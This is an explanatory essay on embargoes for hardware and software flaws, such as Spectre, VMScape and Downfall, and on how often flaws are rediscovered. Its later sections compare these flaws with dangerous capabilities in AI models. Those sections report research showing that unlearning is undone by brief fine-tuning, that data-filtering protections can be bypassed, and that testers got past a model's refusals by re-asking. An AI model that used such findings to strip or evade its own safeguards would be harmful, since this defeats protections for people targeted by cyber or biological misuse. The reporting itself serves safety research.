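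More recent attacks have targeted isolation, a mitigation meant to stop one program from influencing the guesses a processor makes for another. In May 2025 a team at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam published Training Solo, which used the kernel's own code to make the processor guess wrongly about what the kernel would do next. The attacker didn't need to influence those guesses from a separate program, so even perfect isolation between programs would not have stopped the attack. On some Intel processors the team read kernel memory at up to 17 kilobytes a second.

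A day later, researchers at ETH Zurich published Branch Privilege Injection, about eight months after reporting it to Intel in September 2024. The attack broke the Intel isolation that Training Solo had worked around. It exploited a brief delay in updating the processor's record of past jumps. If the processor switched from an ordinary program to the kernel during that delay, it could treat the program's entry as the kernel's own.

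ETH Zurich researchers reported another attack, VMScape, to AMD and Intel on 7 June 2025 and published it on 11 September, 96 days later. Processors did not fully separate guesses made for a virtual machine from those made for the program that manages it on the physical computer. A cloud customer could exploit this to steal the managing program's secrets. The attack affected several generations of AMD processors, including recent ones, and some older Intel processors. It was slow, at 32 bytes a second on one AMD processor, but could still read a short encryption key in seconds.

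Linux developers mitigated VMScape by clearing the processor's record of past jumps before the managing program resumed work, which slowed systems by about 1 per cent on average. They could use an instruction that processors already had, but Downfall needed new microcode, which Intel had to write and computer makers had to test and distribute. That probably partly explains why Downfall's embargo lasted almost a year and VMScape's only three months.

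## When secrecy helps without a complete fix, and who should be told

People who agree to an embargo expect preparation to do more good than an immediate warning. The people who kept Spectre, Downfall and Phoenix secret had no complete fix to wait for, so they needed better reasons than a coming patch. The case for an embargo on such a flaw has four premises:

1. Defenders can use the time to reduce the harm.
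2. Attackers are unlikely to learn of the flaw in the meantime.
3. The circle, meaning the people who know the secret, can include those who must act and still keep it.
4. A date or an event will end the embargo.

All four conditions have to hold. Keeping a flaw secret protects nobody if the people who know about it have nothing to prepare, and preparation comes too late if attackers learn of the flaw first. The earlier cases met the conditions to very different degrees.

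| Case | Could defenders use the time? | Were attackers unlikely to know? | Could the circle include those who had to act? | Would something end the secrecy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS, 2008 | Yes, to write and test patches | Probably, until the leak | Vendors yes, most operators no | Yes, a joint release and a conference talk |
| SS7, the report CISA withheld | No repair was under way | No, companies already sold tracking | No, there were over a thousand operators | No |
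| Rowhammer, Phoenix | Somewhat, for firmware and cloud settings | Probably, as the attack took two person-years | Chip and cloud companies yes, individual owners no | Yes, a date about three months away |
| Spectre and Meltdown | Yes for Meltdown, partly for Spectre | Doubtful by December 2017 | Large companies yes, many others no | Yes, though the date moved twice |

### Useful work and a date to finish it

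One way to test an embargo is to ask everyone told about the flaw what they will have ready when the embargo ends that they don't have now. In 2008 a DNS vendor could answer that it would have a tested patch, and in 2017 operating-system developers could answer that their systems would include KAISER. NVIDIA had a weaker answer for GPUHammer because its main remedy was already in customers' cards, and CISA had no answer for its telecommunications report.

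Secrecy can also delay useful work. Presumably few of the programmers who had to protect their own software against Spectre were told about it during the embargo, so most of them lost seven months and could not start until January 2018.

If the only complete fix is new hardware, waiting for it could mean years of secrecy, so it is sensible to end the embargo when the main mitigation is released. A fixed date also gives people a reason to hurry, but only if they expect the finder to keep to it. The original Spectre deadline passed before the companies had met to work together. When a vendor asks for an extension, the finder can ask again what the extra weeks will produce.

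### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Rediscovery happens when a second party independently finds a flaw that is still secret. Two studies from 2017 produced quite different estimates of how often this occurs.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used a private exploit developer's records of just over 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.) In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76 per cent of the flaws the group was holding. The figure was 0.87 per cent for a typical 90-day period and 40 per cent for the whole 14 years.

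In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris instead counted reports to four software projects. They treated a flaw as rediscovered if two separate parties had reported it.

| Software | Serious flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

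Second reports often came quickly. For Android, 13.9 per cent of flaws had been reported again within one month of the first report, and 20.2 per cent within three months.

Herr and colleagues thought RAND's figures were too low, but the two teams had asked different questions. RAND's team, Ablon and Bogart, compared the flaws in one private stockpile with those the public found. They suggested that exploit developers may look for different flaws and use different methods than people who report to vendors. Herr and colleagues counted flaws found by any two finders, one of which could be Google's own automatic testing system.

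The RAND figures also rest on less data, with accurate dates for only 127 flaws, or about nine a year. Outsiders cannot check these figures. Herr and colleagues published their records, and feedback on their first version led them to remove duplicates from the same person or automatic system. This lowered their figures for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

Both studies probably undercount rediscoveries. If another group found a flaw that was in the RAND stockpile and kept it secret, nobody could record the match. Software projects often stop recording duplicate reports once they have a patch, and finders have little reason to send them. OpenSSL's records credit only one finder for Heartbleed, although two teams found it within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years.

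RAND's 14-year figure may be the most relevant for an unpatchable flaw. Keeping a design flaw secret until owners replace their hardware takes many years, while a short embargo lasts only a few months. Over that many years, even a low annual rate of rediscovery adds up to a substantial chance that someone else will find the flaw.

The averages can also mislead in individual cases. They come from software bugs and leave out leaks, such as the one that ended the DNS secrecy two and a half weeks early. The rates in the two studies also wouldn't have led anyone to expect four reports of Meltdown-type attacks within a few months. Fogh's account of that overlap suggests that someone planning an embargo should check for recent publications on related topics, and assume a higher risk of rediscovery if there are any.

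### Rediscovery with AI tools

The 2017 studies predate AI models that can search code for flaws. Jeff Kaufman's blog post *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) argues that these tools have made long embargoes much riskier. His example begins with Copy Fail, a Linux flaw made public in spring 2026. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim saw that the first fixes were insufficient and shared another patch the same day. Following normal Linux practice, he posted the code change openly but explained its security importance only to a closed list of engineers, who agreed to keep it secret for a few days.

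Someone outside the list noticed the change, worked out what it was for and published their finding, which ended the embargo. Another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, had independently reported the same flaw nine hours after Kim.

Nine hours is very short, but it is one case. Copy Fail had just drawn attention to that kind of weakness, and in 2014 two finders discovered Heartbleed at close to the same time without such tools. A new count of duplicate reports, using Herr and colleagues' method, would be much better evidence of how far the rate has risen.

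Kaufman also tested whether AI models could recognise a security fix from the public code. Given the full change, all three models he tried immediately identified it. When he removed the surrounding description, one classified the change as definitely a security fix, one as probably a fix and one as unlikely to be one. He ran each test once and had no control group, so he warned against reading much into the comparison between models.

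This part of his argument matters most for flaws like Meltdown. KAISER's cover story lasted only while few people looked closely at the Linux changes. An attacker can now cheaply have a model examine every Linux change as it appears. Developers who work in public may have to assume that a mitigation reveals the flaw on the day they post it.

Attackers can use a finished update in the same way. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*, warned in September that AI models are good at deriving an attack from a patch. He agreed with Microsoft that the time available for patching had shrunk to "immediately". In 2008, the DNS vendors relied on this reverse engineering being difficult, and their patch kept the attack method hidden for 13 days.

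Far more people or machines also appear to be searching for flaws. Microsoft's September 2026 update fixed roughly 972 flaws, up from a then-record 570 two months earlier. Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "AI"*, attributes the increase to AI-powered discovery. If vendors can find flaws at this rate, some attackers probably can too. Hardware research may speed up more slowly, since the Phoenix team needed special test boards as well as time to think, but a first search of a public mailing list or a block of code now takes little effort.

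Kaufman favours very short embargoes and expects them to get even shorter. He adds that AI also helps defenders, who may now get useful work done in a period that would once have been too short.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the risk of discovery affects the decision. Suppose publishing a flaw today would cause 100 units of harm, and publishing it after six months of preparation would cause 40. If the secret gets out during those six months, through a leak or because an attacker finds the flaw, the harm is 150. This is worse than publishing today because attackers know about the flaw while most defenders have had no warning.

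At a 5 per cent risk each month, the chance that the secret lasts six months is 0.95 multiplied by itself six times, or about 73.5 per cent. The expected harm from waiting is:

(0.735 × 40) + (0.265 × 150) ≈ 69

Waiting is clearly better than publishing today. But at a 15 per cent monthly risk, the chance that the secret lasts six months falls to about 38 per cent and the expected harm rises to about 109, so publishing is better. The two choices have equal expected harm at a monthly risk of roughly 12 per cent, or about a 55 per cent chance that the secret gets out within six months.

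A shorter embargo may be best. Suppose the most important work comes first, so that three months of preparation would already reduce the harm to 55.

| Monthly risk | Publish today | Wait three months | Wait six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 58 | 46 |
| 5% | 100 | 69 | 69 |
| 15% | 100 | 92 | 109 |

At a 1 per cent risk, the longer embargo is better. At 5 per cent, the length makes almost no difference. At 15 per cent, six months is too long but three months still beats immediate publication. These results support Kaufman's preference for shorter embargoes when rediscovery speeds up, but not abandoning embargoes.

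If preparation does not reduce the harm, publishing after six months still causes 100 units of harm, and a leak causes 150. Waiting is then no better than publishing today, and any risk of a leak makes it worse.

The rates from 2017 would justify a six-month wait in this example. RAND's annual figure implies about a 3 per cent chance of discovery in six months, which gives an expected harm of about 43. Even Android's rate, which had reached 21.6 per cent by six months, gives about 64. Immediate publication would be the better choice only if the rates were several times higher or the preparation much less useful. The usefulness of the preparation is therefore at least as important to establish as the rediscovery rate, and the companies involved can usually judge it better.

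In real embargoes, a late leak normally does less harm than an early one because much of the work is finished, as it was when Spectre became public six days ahead of schedule. But the monthly risk of a leak also tends to rise as more people learn the secret and more of their work becomes visible. The numbers also don't show who suffers the harm. A cloud company may gain a great deal from six months of preparation, while a small hospital that hears nothing until the end gains very little.

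### Whom the chipmakers told about Spectre, and when

Horn told Intel, AMD and Arm about Spectre on 1 June 2017 and let them decide who else should know. SearchSecurity's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018) reports the later dates from an August 2018 panel where Google, Microsoft and Red Hat staff discussed the embargo.

| Date | Who learned, or what began |
|---|---|
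| 1 June 2017 | Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Mid-July | Google's incident-response team |
| Late October | Work to protect web browsers |
| Early November | A joint meeting of chipmakers, finders and a few other vendors |
| Late November | Red Hat |
| 3 January 2018 | The public and US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team |

Google was told late by accident. Horn worked for Google's Project Zero, which doesn't give Google early warning of other companies' flaws. His email to the chipmakers said that he had not told Google and that they were now responsible for informing anyone who needed to know. The chipmakers missed this sentence, which came about a third of the way through the email, according to SearchSecurity's *Meltdown and Spectre disclosure suffered "extraordinary miscommunication"* (2018). They told Microsoft and assumed that Google already knew. Google runs one of the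 largest cloud services and so had some of the most urgent work to do, but Matt Linton of its response team heard about the flaws 45 days after the first report.

The browser delay had a different cause. The companies began working on browsers only after Microsoft told the others that it had built a working attack on one. Browsers were probably the most likely way for attackers to reach home users. A few browser engineers, if told in June, might have seen the danger much earlier.

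Red Hat learned of the flaws in late November, about six weeks before the planned disclosure date. Christopher Robinson, who represented the company on the panel, had to argue for including other commercial Linux companies, even though they helped develop the fixes. Computer makers also had to know before January because they test and distribute Intel's microcode, but SearchSecurity does not report when they were told.

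Robinson said chipmakers rarely talk to one another and dislike sharing information. At the November meeting, Google engineer Paul Turner explained retpoline to Microsoft and other competitors. Linton recalled that until then "we were all afraid to talk to one another".

The circle eventually included thousands of people, and Microsoft's Eric Doerr was surprised that the secret had lasted so long. He expected each added person to make a leak more likely. But no one in the circle is known to have leaked the flaw deliberately. Outsiders worked it out from public clues, so a smaller circle doing the same visible work might not have kept the secret any longer.

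### How large should the circle be?

In July 2018 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on the lessons of Spectre and Meltdown. Manion, speaking for CERT/CC, proposed giving notice in three tiers that follow the supply chain.

The first tier is vendors that created the flawed component and can change it, in this case Intel, AMD and Arm. The second is vendors that build on the component, such as operating system makers. Manion would also put in the second tier any vendor whose own policy requires it to publish quickly, and would tell that vendor late. He cited KRACK, a group of Wi-Fi flaws, as a case where coordinators faced this problem.

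The third tier, for rare cases, includes large cloud companies, internet providers that people need to download the updates, and organisations that protect critical infrastructure such as power and water. Manion thought this last group should at least get enough warning not to be surprised.

He considered the handling of Spectre and Meltdown "reasonably successful" but "arguably tuned too far" towards preventing early publication. CERT/CC would have told more vendors and other organisations, accepting a greater risk of a leak. He knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had told privately, in tens of thousands of cases over 30 years.

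Manion was not a neutral judge, because the chipmakers had left CERT/CC out. His record is still useful evidence that wide notice can work, though most of those cases were ordinary bugs that fewer people wanted to exploit. The DNS embargo also supports him, since CERT told roughly 150 vendors in 2008 and the details stayed private until after the patches came out.

Telling people in stages reduces the risk further. In the invented example, suppose the secret has a 3 per cent chance of leaking each month from a small group and a 15 per cent chance from a larger one. If the larger group hears at the start, the chance of a leak within six months is about 62 per cent. If it hears only at the beginning of the sixth month, the chance falls to about 27 per cent. The expected harm is then about 70 instead of 109, as long as the people told later can finish their share of the work in a month.

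That condition means some organisations cannot be told late. A cloud company that needs to restart its machines can probably plan this in a few weeks, but a Linux vendor that has to write and test a kernel change may need months. When to tell an organisation should therefore depend on how long its part of the work takes, not on its size or its importance as a customer.

The panel members had different tests for admission. Linton favoured objective criteria, such as whether a company maintained an operating system or the software that runs virtual machines. Robinson would admit anyone who could "add value", but pointed out that not everybody needs the full details. Linton's rule is harder to bend in favour of a business partner, while Robinson's is more likely to include a group nobody had thought of, such as the browser engineers.

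A power company given partial notice can prepare staff for an urgent update in January without knowing that processors leak data while running instructions ahead of time. But without those details it cannot weigh the update's drawbacks against its benefits, a complaint Bejtlich made about partial notice in 2008.

### Should governments hear early?

ITPro's *Intel didn't warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public* reports that some current and former American officials were worried because the flaws could have affected national security. On 24 January 2018 the House Energy and Commerce Committee announced that it had written to the heads of Amazon, AMD, Apple, Arm, Google, Intel and Microsoft. In the letter, which CyberScoop quotes, the committee questioned this embargo and embargoes on security flaws "in general".

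Intel replied that it had told only companies that could help protect users. According to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*, Intel argued that warning infrastructure operators would not have produced mitigations any sooner and would have made a leak more likely. Intel also saw little danger to infrastructure, since an attacker has to run a program on a machine to exploit Spectre. It believed that most infrastructure systems were small built-in computers that had no internet access and could run only their own programs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*.

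Intel's description fits a controller on a factory floor, but it fits less well for the ordinary servers that hospitals, utilities and government departments also use. Intel also considered only who could help write mitigations. Someone who runs a hospital network can't change a processor's design, but can arrange staff, find out which machines are affected and plan how to test the updates. Manion said that many organisations spent considerable effort in January just trying to understand the flaws, which distracted them from more urgent security problems.

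The other replies show how easily the decision about whether to tell a government can go unmade. Google saw itself as a neutral finder and left that decision to the affected companies. Arm pointed out that it licenses designs to chipmakers and cannot repair their chips. The software companies largely referred the committee to the chipmakers.

Manion wanted the companies to tell the US government sooner, and possibly other governments too. A government team can warn the operators of critical infrastructure and publish accurate advice on the first day. It can also reach vendors that the original group overlooked. After the hearing, members of Congress wrote to CERT/CC about how such cases are coordinated. They were also concerned that imprecise language could give companies and users a false sense of security, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow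 Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*.

Companies have three main reasons to hesitate. The first is the risk of a leak. Manion knew of no leak from US-CERT or two related teams in the Department of Homeland Security, but other parts of the government have a worse record. A group called the Shadow Brokers obtained hacking tools from the National Security Agency and published them, and one of the flaws they released made the WannaCry worm possible.

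A government might also use the flaw. Herr and colleagues describe the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which American agencies use to decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it for spying and law enforcement. When a company has reported the flaw itself, the government cannot hide it from the vendor, but its agencies can still exploit it before publication. A flaw without a complete fix is more attractive to them because it will keep working against targets that haven't installed the mitigation. The exploits in the RAND study stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years, so agencies that buy such tools are used to exploiting flaws for a long time.

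This danger depends heavily on timing. An agency that learned of Spectre in June 2017 would have had seven months to use it while almost nobody had protection, whereas one that learned two weeks before publication would have had little time to build an attack. RAND found that developing a working exploit took a median of 22 days, and Spectre was harder to exploit than most flaws. However, Horn's working demonstrations would have helped an agency that received them.

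The hardest problem is deciding which governments to tell. If Intel warns the US government, officials in Berlin, Delhi or Beijing can reasonably ask why it left their hospitals and power grids exposed. All of these governments buy Intel's products and can regulate the company. After the flaws became public, rumours circulated that Intel had told Chinese firms with close ties to their government before it told American officials. Intel acknowledged informing some partners but named no Chinese company in its letter.

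Microsoft runs a programme that gives every government it accepts the same terms, with notice of a flaw five days before Microsoft publishes it. Publication of Spectre and Meltdown was planned for 9 January, so members would have received notice on 4 January, a day after the flaws became public. Five days' notice is fair and limits misuse, but it leaves little time for serious preparation and little margin if a flaw leaks early.

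Giving governments about two weeks' notice would have been a better compromise. They would have heard around 26 December, before The Register's story, and their response teams would have had time to write advice and contact the most exposed operators. The teams would not have needed working attack code. A team that can show it keeps secrets and uses them only for defence could be told earlier, although a company would find this hard to verify.

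Manion doubted that one global coordinator could handle every such case. He preferred either a more formal network of national teams, building on CERT/CC's existing links with Japan, Finland and the Netherlands, or an independent body that answered to no single government. Melissa Hathaway makes a broader proposal in a 2026 article whose abstract appears in Schneier (2026), *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. Because AI models now find flaws quickly, she wants governments, vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency teams to treat disclosure as a joint national and international effort.

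Her proposal to include more people is in tension with Kaufman's to allow less time, but both can work if the extra people are told late. Manion likewise said that cases with wide disclosure need shorter embargoes, and a government that joins for the last two weeks adds much less risk than one that joins at the start.

### Reporting laws in China and the European Union

Companies can no longer freely choose whether to tell governments about a flaw. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products, including hardware, to report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rules also restrict anyone from publishing details before the maker has a remedy, and from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker.

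Because of the two-day limit, an agreement to tell no government early is hard to keep once it includes a Chinese manufacturer. Suppose a chipmaker tells a Chinese computer maker about a flaw like Spectre so that it can test new microcode. The computer maker may then have to inform the ministry that week, months before other governments hear of the flaw. If the chipmaker leaves the Chinese company out, that company's customers in every country will wait longer for their updates.

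The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, imposes a narrower duty from 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must report a flaw once it learns that attackers are actively exploiting it. It must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. The national team can delay passing a report to other countries for good security reasons, such as an embargo already under way.

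Intel saw no sign in 2017 that anyone was exploiting Spectre, so the European duty would not have applied during that embargo. Limiting the duty to exploited flaws avoids creating a large government collection of unexploited ones, which would be a tempting target. The duty is less useful against attacks that leave few traces, because a manufacturer cannot report exploitation it cannot detect. If evidence of an attack appears during an embargo, the manufacturer must send its warning within 24 hours, regardless of the publication date the circle has agreed.

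## How a dangerous capability in a trained model differs from a flaw in a chip

When Horn reported Spectre, Intel's engineers could trace the flaw to a particular design feature. A report that an AI model can help with cyberattacks is harder to act on, because the problem may lie in the model itself, in how it responds to requests, in the software around it or in who can use it. The developer can change some of these within hours but can hardly change others at all.

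A dangerous capability is a trained model's ability to help substantially with serious harm, such as cyberattacks or building weapons. Developers usually leave the capability in place and restrict its use with refusals, filters, monitors or limits on access. These safeguards are mitigations, like KAISER or random ports.

### Four layers of an AI system

A model's ability to attack computers is spread across its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and much of it overlaps with ordinary programming skill. A developer therefore can't delete it the way a programmer deletes a faulty line of code.

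Developers then train the model further to refuse harmful requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge intact. A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. To catch jailbreaks, many developers add separate programs, called filters, that check requests and answers. The outermost layer is access, meaning who can use the model and on what terms.

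How much a developer can change depends on where the weights are. Users reach a hosted model through its developer's servers, but the weights of an open-weight model are public, so anyone can copy and alter them. The times below are rough estimates.

| Layer | Hosted model | Open-weight model after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The developer can restrict or withdraw it within hours | The developer cannot recall copies |
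| Filters | The developer can adjust them in hours or days | Anyone running a copy can leave them out |
| Refusals | The developer can retrain them in days or weeks | Anyone with modest skills can train them away |
| Capability | No reliable removal, and a new model takes months | It stays in every copy |

### Attempts to remove a capability after training

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge and keep the rest. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on a version of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. They measured the results with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. Random guessing scores 25 per cent, and the original model scored 70 per cent.

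The researchers then tried to recover the knowledge. Some attacks used only specially written prompts. Others tampered with the model, for example by fine-tuning it (briefly training it on new text). The table gives results for four of the eight methods.

| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Writing quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
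| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Prompting recovered fairly little, and no unlearned model scored above 39 per cent afterwards. Tampering brought seven of the eight models back to between 57 and 71 per cent. Che and colleagues found that 16 steps of fine-tuning, each a single adjustment of the weights, could undo leading methods. TAR resisted, but the model it produced could barely write fluently. Unlearning is therefore useful against people who can only send prompts, but much less useful against anyone who has the weights.

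In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence that fine-tuning on biology papers recovered knowledge the model still had, rather than simply teaching it the subject again. They fine-tuned unlearned models for 200 steps, using eight pieces of text at a time, and nearly all the lost performance on WMDP-Bio returned. For models unlearned with ELM and RMU, even general Wikipedia text restored the original scores. Such text could hardly have taught the models so much specialist biology, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

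The team's own method held up better against Wikipedia text but failed against related biology papers. They could reduce the scores again by reapplying the unlearning update they had already calculated. A developer that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model could do this with little computation after each customer's training, but could not do it to a copy on someone else's computer.

Two newer methods may be harder to reverse, though neither is yet a complete fix. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that earlier methods mainly change the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity, which retraining quickly restores. Its method targets weaker patterns, and less knowledge returned in its tests. *BLADE* (2026), which introduced another method a few months later, reports that its models still regained some of the removed knowledge after one pass of retraining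 on that material.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

The best counter-evidence comes from models trained without the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list linked to dangerous biology, about 8 per cent of the main training documents. The models did much worse on questions about that subject but showed no measurable loss on unrelated questions.

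The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training.

The protection had a large gap, though. When the researchers included a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. A search tool could supply the missing knowledge in the same way. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, helped. But no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

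Running the fine-tuning is also cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack on an O'Brien model takes about ten hours on a single high-end processor. At $5 an hour, that costs $50. They assume that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expected getting that text to be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make. That cost could stop a lone amateur, but probably not a government. And if one capable group publishes a retrained copy, anyone can download it.

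Suitable data is easier to find for some models. Maiwald's team trained models to predict protein properties, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins, which are in a public database, restored the lost performance for at most $79 of computing time. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also found weaknesses in the data filtering of Evo 2, an open-weight genetics model, though it described the model's current abilities as limited and not readily usable for harm.

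Results with finer filters are more encouraging. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. An unfiltered model could have matched the medical-text performance of their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Restoring the medical knowledge after token filtering also took 13 times as much text as restoring it after RMU unlearning.

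These models are tiny by current standards, and the evidence on larger ones conflicts. Rathi and Radford found that attackers needed a smaller share of the original training effort as models grew. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for one measure of their protein models.

Filtering probably works best for precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data, as O'Brien's team suggests. Cyberattacks depend more on general skills, such as reading code and noticing mistakes. A filter strict enough to remove those skills would also make the model much less useful to programmers. Because filtering happens before training, it can protect only the next model, much as a new processor design protects only future buyers.

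### What CSET predicted in 2022

Andrew Lohn and Wyatt Hoffman of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) saw some of these problems early. Their 2022 paper, *Securing AI*, describes four ways in which flaws in machine-learning systems tend to differ from ordinary software flaws. The paper is mainly about attacks that make a system err, such as altered images that fool a classifier, so not all of it applies to dangerous capabilities.

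They expected patches to be harder to make, and this has been their most accurate prediction. In one competition to protect an image classifier, the winning entry reduced the classifier's accuracy from 79 to 62 per cent, yet attacks still succeeded more than half the time. The unlearning results show much the same pattern, and TAR is the extreme case.

Lohn and Hoffman also thought many systems would remain vulnerable because vendors could not or would not repair them. OpenAI, for instance, had decided that a bug in GPT-3 did not justify retraining the model at an estimated cost of $4.6 million. Lohn and Hoffman's prediction has held up too, but their conclusion that responsibility would move from vendors to users fits only some cases. The developer of a hosted model still controls its filters and access, and the user of a dangerous capability may be the attacker.

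The third difference they gave was that a flaw might be specific to one user's system, because people adapt models to their own needs. This fits altered copies of open-weight models well, but it is less true of a popular hosted model, where a jailbreak one customer finds may work for many others.

The least accurate prediction has been that published attacks would be unreliable and therefore of little practical use. Fine-tuning attacks now work against most unlearning methods. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, by asking again a few times. CSET's advice to publish more working attacks therefore needs more caution today.

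### How far the comparison with Spectre holds

Lohn and Hoffman compared machine-learning flaws with Spectre and Meltdown, and the comparison is good in several respects. A model's ability to find flaws in code helps programmers repair them, just as speculative execution makes computers faster. In both cases the harm comes from a useful feature, so a mitigation usually removes some of the benefit. Retpoline and KAISER slowed computers, and a model that refuses to discuss attack code is less helpful to a company testing its own network.

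Later products also inherit the problem, as Downfall showed for Intel's processors. AI developers train each new model to be better at programming, so its ability to attack software is likely to improve too. Chip designers could build a specific protection against Meltdown into new hardware, but nobody has an equivalent way to separate a model's ability to attack software from its ability to defend it.

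The comparison is weaker on whether there is a flaw. Intel's customers could reasonably say that its chips had failed to keep programs apart, whatever the specification allowed. A model that writes attack code for an authorised tester has done what it was asked to do. The same answer could help a criminal, and nobody can tell from the model's weights which use is involved. A jailbreak is closer to an ordinary flaw, because the developer intended the model to refuse.

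A test on release day also gives only a minimum for the severity of a capability, because people can later get more out of the unchanged model just by giving it better instructions, more tools or more computing time. Better Rowhammer attacks, by contrast, took specialist work. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated what the models it tested can do, because it capped the amount of text they could process in each test and did not tune its methods to individual open-weight models.

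The largest difference for disclosure is who gets hurt. Spectre threatened people whose data was on an affected processor, and they or their cloud company could install the mitigations. A hospital attacked by someone using a model may never have used that model. It cannot change the model's filters or weights, though it can patch the software the attacker would target. Ordinary flaws are disclosed to vendors and deployers, but telling only a model's developer and customers would not warn such a hospital.

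### A hosted model

A developer that learns its hosted model gives criminals substantial help can tighten the filters, ban accounts or withdraw the model for everyone at once. Intel could not do this with processors it had already sold.

Withdrawing a model ends access to the capability as long as nobody has stolen the weights. It does not remove attack code that people have already obtained, and it takes the model away from defenders too. A developer may prefer to keep the model available to a small group of defenders, but then safety depends on choosing that group well. The capability remains in the weights, so the danger returns if the developer widens access again without better safeguards.

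### An open-weight model

Once its weights are public, a dangerous model is in some ways harder to deal with than a flawed chip. Processors eventually wear out, whereas copying a model costs almost nothing. Intel could send microcode updates to computers already in use, but a model's developer cannot make anyone install a safer version. AISI concludes that releasing the weights of a highly capable model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

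Publication also has benefits, as AISI acknowledges. A company can run the model privately without sending data to the developer, and researchers can study it closely. The risk may decline if defenders repair the software flaws the model can find, although the model does not change.

The best time to test an open-weight model is before its weights are published. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, before Moonshot's planned release of the weights at the end of the month. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model was better at cyberattacks than any earlier open-weight model, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping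 with them. Moonshot could still delay publication or retrain the model. After publication, the same findings would have been useful mainly as a warning to defenders.

### A withdrawn model whose equal appears elsewhere

Withdrawing a model does not stop other companies from building one with the same abilities. In April 2026 AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability yet, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. If Anthropic had permanently withdrawn Mythos Preview that month, GPT-5.5 would still have existed, with similar abilities.

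Open-weight models usually take longer to catch up. On AISI's short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from February. In longer simulated attacks it matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

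Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models vary. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry explains that the research organisation Epoch AI found GLM-5.3 to be six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Across general abilities, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and suggests that public ones understate the gap by almost half. AISI used its own tasks, which may reduce this problem, but it warned that past lags do not show how soon open-weight models will match the April 2026 jump.

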